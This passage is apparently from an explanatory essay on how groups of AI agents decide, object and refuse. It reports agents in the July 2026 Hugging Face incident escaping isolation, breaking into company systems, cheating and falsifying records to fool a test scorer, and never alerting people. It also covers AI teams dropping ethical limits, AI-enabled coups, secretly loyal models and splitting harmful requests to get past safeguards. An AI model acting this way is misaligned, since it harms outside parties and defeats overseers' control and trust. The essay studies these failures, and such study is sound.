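The agents tended to propose compromises. Suppose the expert correctly ranks an item second, everyone else ranks it eighth, and the team settles on the average. Two agents would place it fifth, four would place it between sixth and seventh, and eight would place it just below seventh. The real teams also did worse relative to their expert as they grew from two agents to eight. On the moon task, teams whose other agents proposed more compromises tended to fall further short of their expert (a correlation of 0.55).

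Compromise also protected teams from sabotage. Teams with one agent instructed to sabotage the ranking did almost as well as teams without one. If seven agents correctly rank an item second and a saboteur ranks it fifteenth, the average is only 3.6. But giving every view equal weight limits the influence of any single member, including one who could correct the group's mistakes.

These ranking tasks used two small, older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of different, often stronger models five sets of test questions. The table shows scores averaged across the five sets.

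| Method | Average score |
| :- | :-: |
| **Separate answers and a majority vote** | 55.0% |
| **Discussion without naming the expert** | 60.8% |
| **Best single model** | 63.8% |
| **Discussion after naming the expert** | 68.0% |
| **Perfect choice of agent for each question** | 73.9% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert even when they knew who it was. But that range comes from teams that didn't know, measured against the perfect choices in the table's last row. Teams that did know fell 4% to 24% short of that standard and beat the best single model on four of the five sets. The comparison with the single model favors the teams, though, because the researchers named the best agent for each question, which gave away part of the answer. The evidence that agents average away expertise is therefore much stronger for the ranking tasks than for the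 test questions.

### Correcting a bad teammate

Group members can also object to a colleague's conduct. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) ran 720 three-minute games in which four agents made soup together. In most games, one agent had secret instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. It promised one job and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places. Its instructions fixed its behaviour, so its teammates could recover only by working around it.

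In about nine games out of ten, or more, at least one teammate noticed the problem and directed a correction at the right player. But teams recovered well only when a single message both named the player and described what had gone wrong, such as a pot that held only tomatoes. Such messages appeared in 61% of games with the player that broke its promises, but in only 31% of games with the one that misplaced ingredients. Teams in the second group barely recovered. Better messages may not have caused the recoveries, because a problem that is easy to describe may also be easy to fix.

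The researchers also gave agents a stronger prompt, with instructions to identify whoever was causing a problem and confront that player directly. The table gives the average number of soups.

| Bad teammate | Milder prompt | Stronger prompt |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **None** | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| **Breaks promises** | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| **Takes over others' jobs** | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| **Misplaces ingredients** | 2.7 | 4.8 |

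The stronger prompt helped most with the fault that was hardest to trace, but healthy teams given it lost three soups out of eight. Their members blamed each other for ordinary delays, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. If misplaced ingredients were the only possible fault, the stronger prompt would increase average output only if more than 59% of teams had a player who misplaced them (3.0/(3.0 + 2.1)). Time pressure probably makes the loss from false accusations unusually large. Reviewers with a week to check a program could tolerate more false alarms.

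### Can a group appoint someone to object?

Defenders of groups without dissent can reply that an agent doesn't need a private motive to object. A company could assign one agent to look for faults, as Claude Code users can when they appoint a devil's advocate.

Research on people gives some support to the idea that groups make worse decisions when nobody objects. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. But in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared appointed critics with people who really disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters led their groups to produce more and better solutions. In a related study, the appointed critic led people to think of more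 arguments for the view they already held.

An appointed critic may be less useful than a sincere one because its objections are less informative. Suppose one plan in five has a serious flaw. A sincere reviewer objects to 90% of flawed plans and 10% of sound ones, so an objection raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 69%. An objection from a critic who has to object to every plan leaves the chance at 20%. The sincere reviewer's objection is informative because it depends on what the reviewer found, and the objections of an agent without private motives could depend on its findings too. The company should therefore tell its critic to report a flaw only if it finds one.

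Even an automatic objection can be useful if it comes with evidence. If a critic supplies an input that crashes the program, the others can run the program on that input and check, whatever the critic's reasons for looking. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, one agent persuaded the group in this way to withdraw its approval of faulty code.

Few experiments have tested appointed critics in groups of AI agents. The team with a planner, an actor and a critic did no better than a single agent with equal computing power. The stronger prompt in the soup game is another partial test, since it made every agent responsible for finding faults. As expected, this led agents to accuse teammates who had done nothing wrong.

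Debate has a mixed record too. Pavlova and Tanaka cite studies in which debate improved models' answers to factual and mathematical questions, and others in which discussion turned right answers into wrong ones or did no better than a vote. Pappu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Choi and co-authors reporting that nearly all the benefit of debating and then voting comes from the vote. Pappu and colleagues' own teams scored about 6 points higher on average with discussion than with a vote alone, but almost half of that advantage came from one of the five question sets.

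Another remedy is to have everyone answer privately before the discussion. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested this on people in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Participants who wrote down their judgment before hearing the others conformed much less. Pappu and colleagues collected private answers before each discussion, and Pavlova and Tanaka collected first guesses, but their agents still compromised or agreed on wrong answers. Neither experiment included a comparison without this step, so it may have helped without being enough.

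Telling agents how to weigh each other's reports has worked better. In a version of the Flag Game where every agent saw all the reports, this raised the share of right answers from 54% to 81%. But when agents talked in pairs, encouraging them too strongly to rely on others spread mistakes.

An appointed objector also needs colleagues who respond. Infobae reports on a study by Anthropic and the MATS research programme in which agents with different jobs worked together by email. When some raised ethical concerns, colleagues who weren't considering ethics ignored their messages or left them out of later conversations. A company could require its agents to answer every objection before they sign off a program, though none of these experiments tested such a rule.

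## What happens when the shared objective is wrong?

The agents in the Flag Game disagreed about a fact. But a group can have all its facts right and still carry out an order that nobody should have given. A member can then try to stop the group by refusing to take part.

Suppose the company tells its ten reviewers to delete old access records, and its list wrongly includes records it needs to trace a past break-in. Each reviewer deletes 1,000 records a day, and someone notices the mistake after three days. A group that follows the order at once has deleted 30,000 records by then, so it does more harm than a group that spends the first two days arguing and deletes only 10,000.

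Slowness is a crude protection because it delays good plans too. Suppose a company makes 100 plans: 95 are sound and earn 1 unit each, and five are harmful. The table shows the total result for three kinds of group.

| What the group does | Each harmful plan costs 10 | Each harmful plan costs 30 |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **Carries out every plan** | 45 | −55 |
| **Carries out half the plans, whether sound or harmful** | 22.5 | −27.5 |
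| **Refuses four of the five harmful plans and five of the sound ones** | 80 | 60 |

Carrying out fewer plans of every kind helps only if the plans do more harm than good overall, as they do in the last column. Selective refusal does better in both columns, even though the group wrongly blocks five sound plans. This supports selective refusal rather than quarrelling in general, and only if members can recognise a harmful plan and stop it by refusing.

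### Fifty people or fifty copies

Suppose a ruler wants to arrest opponents on false charges and needs fifty people to carry out the order. Each of them refuses with probability 0.05. If they decide independently, all fifty comply with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. If fifty copies of one model do the same jobs and always make the same decision, they all comply with probability 0.95.

Each order gets 2.5 refusals on average, whether it goes to people or to copies of an AI system. People's refusals are spread out, so most orders get at least one. The copies all refuse the same few orders, and the rest go through unopposed. This correlation weakens refusal as a check, much as it weakens a majority vote.

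Because of the same correlation, if one copy of the model refuses, all fifty do, and the ruler can't find a more willing copy. A model that refuses would block even an order that needs only one participant, which a single person would carry out 95% of the time.

Real groups fall between these extremes, because people influence one another and copies with different contexts may decide differently. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that agents will probably behave far more alike than people do, though differences in the models and contexts that organisations use would partly offset this. If the fifty copies make a single shared decision half the time and decide independently the other half, the probability that they all comply is 0.51 (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.08).

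Different contexts can also help the ruler, who could try many wordings of the order on single copies, delete each copy that refuses, and send the wording that works to all fifty copies. If the model refuses 95% of wordings and the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of fifty wordings will work.

The figure of 0.08 also makes the human check look stronger than it often is, because it assumes the ruler needs all fifty people and can't replace any of them. If 45 were enough, the order would go through about 96% of the time. If the ruler could replace anyone who refused, finding fifty willing people would take about 53 requests on average. But the people who refused would know about the plan and could warn others, which a deleted copy couldn't do.

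### A team that worked around its objectors

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that behave well alone still do so in a group. The researchers, from Anthropic, the MATS research programme and the Constellation Institute, gave 12 simulated tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. Their main results are for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

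Ten of the tasks were requests to a consulting firm, each based on a real case in which a US federal agency acted against an organisation for offences such as cheating on emissions tests or discriminating against borrowers. The teams included managers, specialists and interns who communicated by email, and one agent wrote the final proposal. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

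AI graders gave each consulting proposal a business score and an ethics score, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The ethics score measured how well a proposal followed the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, so it isn't a general measure of morality. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured results such as the share of sepsis cases the programs missed.

Across the 12 tasks, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one consulting task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. Its most profitable customers earned it 3.2 times as much per dollar lent because they frequently extended their loans, refinanced them or paid late fees. These customers often came from poorer households and certain minority communities.

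A team of agents proposed that a bank find customers in low-income areas and steer them into repeated refinancing. A single agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve their finances. According to a summary by Shen and colleagues, the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, while the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. Some of the team's members had raised ethical concerns, but these led only to a plan for documents that would help the bank defend itself against regulators.

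Shen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the division of labour. Agents that searched the web or made financial projections saw only their own part of the problem and tended to drop any ethical limit their instructions didn't mention. A single agent saw the whole request and considered the ethics explicitly.

Objections also failed to spread, because agents working on narrow tasks ignored or excluded the colleagues who raised them. When some agents refused, the others carried on without them, so the agent that wrote the proposal was less likely to refuse. A refusal stops a plan only if the plan can't go ahead without the member who refuses, and these teams could replace such members as easily as a ruler with plenty of willing officials could.

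Every agent in one team ran the same model, yet only some objected. Their roles gave them different information and instructions, which supports the doubt that fifty copies would decide as one. Agents may also recognise that something is wrong and still take part. Infobae reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did this.

In the news task, the team scored low on ethics because its agents failed to coordinate on a limit in their shared objective, not because they efficiently pursued a bad goal. Their instructions were to get as many views as possible while keeping misinformation to at most 5%. One agent promised in the documentation to keep misinformation low, while another wrote code that moved misleading articles up the list. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% in a single agent's version.

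The scoring explains some of the gap in the consulting tasks. A refusal earned almost full marks for ethics, and the business graders marked down proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one. But refusals account for only about 22% of the difference in ethics scores. People also rated 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them, and they gave teams an average of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't show how much human raters would agree.

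The gap was much smaller in most tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **Consulting** | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| **News recommendations** | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In consulting, the teams' advantage in business scores also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062. Much of the earlier advantage may therefore have come from proposals that a single agent would have declined to write. On two consulting tasks, about a car plant and an election, teams still wrote a few proposals with very low ethics scores, so a small average gap doesn't rule out serious failures.

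In the news task, moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, 0.213. A team running Opus 4.5 scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent, but still lower than a single Opus 4.5 agent. Better training can therefore improve a group without making it as careful as one of its members would be alone.

The results also differed between developers. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, but OpenAI's models showed little or none. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams running GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails properly. Changing the teams' structure made little difference across 90 variations of the consulting firm.

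The study included no human teams, and human organisations were responsible for the cases that inspired its consulting tasks, so it can't show that AI teams behave worse than people. It does show that testing one agent may reveal little about a group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reaches the same conclusion.

### Why rulers have needed other people

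Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people. An illegal attempt to seize power can fail if enough soldiers, police officers and officials refuse to go along with it. If obedient AI workers could do these jobs, that check would disappear. Shulman's police force of loyal copies is an extreme version of this.

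Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials with AI systems loyal to the leader instead of the law. Someone could also give systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve the public but will help one person take power. A small group might also have sole access to AI good enough at planning or cyberattacks to give the group a decisive advantage. Secret loyalties are a particular problem for those who defend having AI refuse unlawful orders, because a model could refuse every such order in a test and still obey the person it is secretly loyal to.

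O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a similar argument about government. They add that ordinary workers can resist a coup by withholding work the economy depends on. They expect obedient AI to be especially useful to a lawbreaker because it has no private interests. Human officials may refuse to help because they fear prison, and accomplices may testify in exchange for lighter sentences. An AI agent without self-interest has neither motive, and its owner may be able to erase its memory.

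Self-interest can therefore protect the public from a group with a bad objective, even though it wastes effort when the objective is good. This counts against the third premise of the argument for AI agents, that removing private motives adds no new failures. Without those motives, a group with a bad objective would complete its task more dependably, but the public wouldn't endorse the result.

The argument is a forecast about governments that don't exist yet, and its strength depends partly on how often people refuse orders. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level. If 65% of officials were that obedient, a ruler who could replace the rest would need to ask only about 77 people to find fifty who would obey. But a coup usually has to succeed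 quickly and in secret, which leaves little time to replace people and makes each refusal more dangerous to the ruler.

Coup leaders who relied on AI would also be taking a risk. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one reader argued that coup leaders would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use people to control it. A system with aims of its own could then keep the power for itself. The reader therefore thought that a human coup attempt would make an AI takeover more likely.

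### The case for obedience

AI systems might have harmful aims of their own, which is another reason to want them to be obedient. Someone who gives an obedient agent a lawful order can predict what it will do and correct it if the order was a mistake. An agent that follows its own judgement may refuse because it has misunderstood the situation or because its developers gave it poor values.

Mistaken refusals could easily outnumber justified ones. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. In 1,000 orders, it makes about one justified refusal and ten mistaken ones, so about 9% of its refusals are justified. If a hospital or power company is staffed by fifty copies of the model and they refuse together, it could lose its whole workforce over one misunderstanding. An attacker could cause this by forging evidence that a lawful order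 is unlawful.

A company could limit the damage by letting a person review each refusal and overrule it. This works when the reviewer is honest and the refusal is a mistake. But if the reviewer is the person who gave the wrongful order, the refusal achieves nothing. The power to overrule would have to belong to someone else, such as a court or an independent official, and their review would take longer.

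Obedience also keeps responsibility with the people in charge, since they can't blame the agent for a decision they made. Some members of the public seem to agree. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) describes a scenario, apparently set in a military hierarchy, in which an AI rejected a person's instructions and passed information to a superior. Twenty participants (71%) judged this bad behaviour. Some complained that the AI had acted without permission, and one said it couldn't take responsibility for the consequences. Five others had mixed views, generally because they thought the AI was trying to keep people safe. The sample is small, and the AI went beyond refusing by passing on information.

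Refusing an order and acting against it carry different risks. An agent that declines to delete records leaves them as they were, while one that locks out its manager or contacts the police is following its own plan. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) supports agents that step in when an order would lead to harm, but it also discusses when they shouldn't. One of its examples is HAL, the fictional spaceship computer that disobeys and endangers its crew. The danger of AI acting on its own judgement is therefore a stronger argument against intervention than against refusal, though stopping halfway through a job can also do harm.

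Obedience also doesn't guarantee that anyone will be accountable. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American prison warden who forges a medical note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden for damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue unless the law changed, because the agent isn't a legal person and the state might be immune.

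### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a compromise between complete obedience and independent moral judgement, in which AI agents would serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The agents would follow a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, at least in high-stakes work such as government. Soldiers already have a similar duty to disobey some unlawful orders. Supporters of the proposal say in Lawfare that governments should use AI agents for this kind of work only if they have been trained this way.

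The proposal contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that serves their principal. Suppose breaking a law would earn the principal 10 units, with a 5% chance of a fine of 100. The expected fine is 5, which is less than the gain, so a henchman breaks the law. A law-following agent refuses even if nobody could find out.

Older proposals often assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current AI systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical assessment of the proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies its central innovation as giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes legal alignment,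 the study of whether and how AI should obey the law, as an emerging research field.

In the discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, one participant objected that an AI that followed human preferences would already obey any obviously good law, so developers should ask whether something other than law would be a better guide. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that carefully followed the law than among agents that ignored it and pursued their own objectives. Laws also have the advantage that people other than the agent's principal usually write them.

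That advantage disappears if the ruler controls the legislature or the courts and can make a wrongful order legal. The law may also be unclear when it matters most, such as when two candidates claim to have won an election. Many harmful orders are also lawful, including the company's mistaken order to delete its own records.

Splitting up the work can also hide its purpose from the agents doing it. An agent that only draws up a list of addresses may not know that the list is for unlawful arrests. Shen and colleagues cite earlier research in which dividing a harmful request into harmless-looking parts made it easier to get past a model's safeguards. The teams they tested also overlooked ethical limits when they divided the work, even though nobody was trying to deceive them. A law-following group might therefore need at least one member that sees the whole plan and can stop it.

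Supporters of obedience need to show that someone outside the chain of command would discover a wrongful order and stop it in time, even if no subordinate refused or testified. They also need to show that those who gave it would face consequences. If courts, legislatures or independent inspectors can do this reliably, refusals by AI agents would add little protection and could be mistaken.

Supporters of refusal need to show that models can recognise an unlawful order when they see only their own part of the work, keep refusing when someone rewords it, and rarely refuse lawful orders. The results with Opus 4.5 suggest that training can help, but the news task shows that this may not carry over to every kind of group work.

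They also need a way to keep models that refuse from being replaced or retrained. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that every legal limit on an agent makes it less useful to a principal who wants to break the law, so some customers will prefer henchmen that break it for them, if they can buy them. A ruler who controls the model could also retrain it. The ruler would have to persuade, threaten or replace fifty officials individually, but could remove the refusals of all fifty copies of a model with one change to its weights.

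## What did the agents in the Hugging Face incident show?

In the coup scenarios a person gives the orders, but in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents, nearly all copies of one model, carried out a large joint project that nobody had ordered. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well agents can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each its own task and meant them to work in isolation. Some found a way to leave notes for one another in a system they all used to install software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face and reached private data. Agents on the board also tried to deceive the software that would score their tests, partly by falsifying records of what they had done.

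The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The group was nearly uniform, but OpenAI hadn't given it a shared objective, and each agent started out trying to pass its own task.

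### How the investigators worked

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and many were millions of tokens long. They could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the action that sent them, so they probably had nearly all the activity on the main board.

The investigators couldn't read that much in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it was often biased toward the agent whose transcript it was reading. They warn that it may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

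OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators also didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their claims. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had led to the behaviour.

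### What the agents did for one another

ExploitGym's developers estimate that agents can't exploit 30–40% of its programs in the way the tasks require. OpenAI's agents often concluded that their own task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat. A method that fooled the scorer on one task would probably work on the others, so it was a public good of the kind Olson described. A self-interested agent would have left the work of finding it to the other agents.

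Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding of this sort. The main board began with one agent's request for help, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About half of the messages and files that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only 5% dealt with things like plans and assignments. Agents often passed on discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some handed over their notes when they were running out of time.

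One such handover gave the group a leader. About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder and could run for much longer. The founder sent it a file of findings. The newcomer then gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received one often passed parts of it to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from this leader, directly or through others.

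Some agents that were nearly out of time also volunteered for experiments that might help the others learn about the scorer but could make the volunteer fail. The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its work and stopped, so no agent could watch its own scoring. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The experiment adds 3 expected passes to the group's total and takes away 0.05. An agent would volunteer if it valued that total, but not if it cared only about its own score.

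Several volunteers needed persuading. The lead appointed recruiters, some of whom applied a lot of pressure. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The agent apparently went ahead, partly because it thought fairness required it. Another agent, which had invented one type of experiment, cancelled its own experiment minutes before the end because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit.

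These agents therefore gave their own results some weight, but less than self-interested agents would have. The volunteers resemble the members of Shulman's superorganism, who would sacrifice themselves for a common aim. However, many of the volunteers expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they were giving up very little.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. This is easy to see in the experiments on the scorer, where an agent that had stopped running couldn't use what it had revealed, but the others could. The rest of the judgement is harder to check because nobody ran the same number of agents separately for comparison.

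### Where the coordination broke down

The agents had to invent their own rules for sharing files and tools. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't responding. A teammate had a spare copy, but under the team's rules, only the owner could write to that location. The teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate.

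The same rules failed at other times. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that someone had overwritten its files even though it had asked everyone to hold off. It couldn't tell whether whoever did it was careless or malicious.

The lead complained of too much duplicated effort. A useful convention could also take a long time to spread. On 9 July, one agent set up a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. The first clear case the investigators found of an agent copying the idea came about eight hours after that. Mailboxes eventually held more than 19,000 messages. The agents' shared weights may have helped two of them think of the same solution, but the others still had to learn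 that it existed.

Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. On 13 July, an agent confused two names, posted as someone else and set off an action nobody wanted. Agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that two messages came from the same sender. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

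Parallel experiments could also fail together. On the evening of 9 July, one agent warned the others to stop a test because all the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the previous five minutes. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators didn't confirm that the test was responsible.

The group's largest mistake was a shared false belief that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They had concluded this after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI wasn't using such a check. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks, and according to Wijk and colleagues they could have had perfect scores just by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent most of the next three days trying to get around the nonexistent check,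 and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about it.

The mistake was understandable. People who read the same paper might have made it too, and agents that stopped running as soon as they submitted had few ways to discover it. But hundreds of agents planned their work around the same reading of the paper, so good teamwork only let them put more effort into the wrong problem.

### Who objected, and what came of it

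Agents on the board often corrected one another about facts, but few of their objections concerned whether the group should be doing what it was doing at all. When their machines began to restart without warning, some agents blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts with no such shortage, and the group dropped the theory. One agent confidently predicted when the next restarts would come, and others quickly showed it was wrong.

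Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Participation rose quickly from about 20% once an agent confirmed there was a way in. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it may not be true of every participating agent.

The 90% figure also doesn't describe how the model behaves in general. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, only about 1,200 used the board, and they usually found it while looking for a way to cheat. Most of the agents that joined the attack had begun to break the rules before they met each other.

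Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused completely. It saw that another agent was probably trying to reach hidden records, called this malicious and decided to stay away. The attack continued without it, and no task depended on a particular agent's consent. With 533 agents on the board, even 50 refusals would have left more than 480 to do the work.

A second agent obtained a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but decided not to use it that way because of the ethical risk. It still kept using login details that it had no right to use.

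In the clearest case of a successful objection, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It questioned whether this would be manipulative and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as an attempt to manipulate someone outside the test, and the first agent obeyed. The vetoing agent had the same name as the one that had helped lead the break-in by finding the Hugging Face login details and the first way into the company's systems.

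That veto worked because the agent proposing the email asked first and was willing to accept a no. Agents rarely asked whether the attack itself should go ahead. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its second reason, that peers were doing it, resembles the conformity that researchers have measured in simpler experiments.

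No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one. Some instead took their concerns about the group to the board, which the group itself used.

Independent human observers would probably have spoken up more. If each of 700 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that nobody would report it is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,100. Real employees influence one another and often keep quiet about wrongdoing, so the true chance of silence would be higher. But they would also have had reasons to speak up that these agents lacked, such as fear of prosecution.

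### Why did they cooperate?

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model look for reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents gave more than one reason, though the investigators didn't check the model's classifications closely.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| :- | :-: |
| **To learn about the scorer or gain access to it** | 97 |
| **To find solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
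| **To obtain login details or tools that agents could share** | 66 |
| **To explore an opportunity** | 44 |
| **To carry out another agent's assignment** | 25 |
| **To reset the program they were meant to exploit** | 25 |
| **To help other agents or the group** | 21 |

These results suggest that a shared predicament explains much of the cooperation. Nearly all the agents were trying to get something that could help with their own tasks, and working together was a good way to do it. People in the same situation might also cooperate. But the shared predicament doesn't explain why agents kept helping when they were about to stop running, or why some ran experiments that could benefit only others.

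Training may explain more of the agents' behavior. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which fits what OpenAI's Noam Brown has said about the company's recent models. Agents trained this way might treat a stranger's request as an instruction. One volunteer reasoned that it should obey the collective and that the coordinator expected a sacrifice.

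In their reasoning, the agents also often wrote that they wanted to help their peers, and several agents called their own actions altruistic. Wijk and colleagues describe this as a general inclination. It may result from the same training, in which case the two explanations describe one cause at different stages. The investigators couldn't test this because they had no access to the internal model and the training was outside their remit.

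In its technical report, published the same day, OpenAI describes the incident as a by-product of agents trying to solve their tests, and says communication between agents isn't a problem in itself but can create risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*, the company blamed four patterns: cheating to get a high score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

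The last of these gives the group more influence over its members than a common predicament would. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* also reports OpenAI's finding that the board changed some agents' reasoning and made them more willing to take risks. One agent noticed that it had drifted from its original task to working for the swarm. If OpenAI is right, the agents got much of their shared objective from each other, and it replaced the one they had been given. By then, they were acting as a faction against their principal, and their willingness to help one another made the faction more effective.

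The two reports aren't independent confirmations, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims.

Agents apparently behaved similarly elsewhere. Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki* describes agents that began using a public website as a bulletin board in May 2026 and discussed how to cheat in tests. About half used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. At one point, a volunteer moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. When the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". This makes the July board look less like an isolated event, though evidence from similar models in similar tests doesn't show how other developers' agents would behave.

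OpenAI's planned remedies include stronger isolation, less internet access and closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Whether isolation is enough depends partly on how readily agents use each other's work without being told to.

### Sharing notes without knowing it

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues tested this in October and early November (*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, 2026). They gave four copies of a model short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. All four could read and change the same notes, but the instructions described the notes as a convenience for the agent's own work and never mentioned other agents.

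Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, agent A had to add the digits of 659838, which gives 39, and agent B had to add the digits of 861298, which gives 34. Both then had to report the product, 1,326. Neither had the other's number, so unless they guessed luckily, they could succeed only if each found the other's result in the notes.

A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. The table shows how often both agents running GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer, out of 50 runs in each version.

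| Notes and instructions | Original | Rebuilt |
| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **Shared notes, told to check them again before submitting** | 49 | 47 |
| **Shared notes, not told to check again** | 1 | 0 |
| **Private notes, told to check again** | 0 | 0 |
| **Shared notes that already held the partner's result, told to check again** | 50 | 50 |

Every agent with shared notes checked them at the start, when the notes were still empty. The partner usually wrote its result one step later. Agents told to check again found it. Without that instruction, hardly any looked a second time, and many didn't write down their own result.

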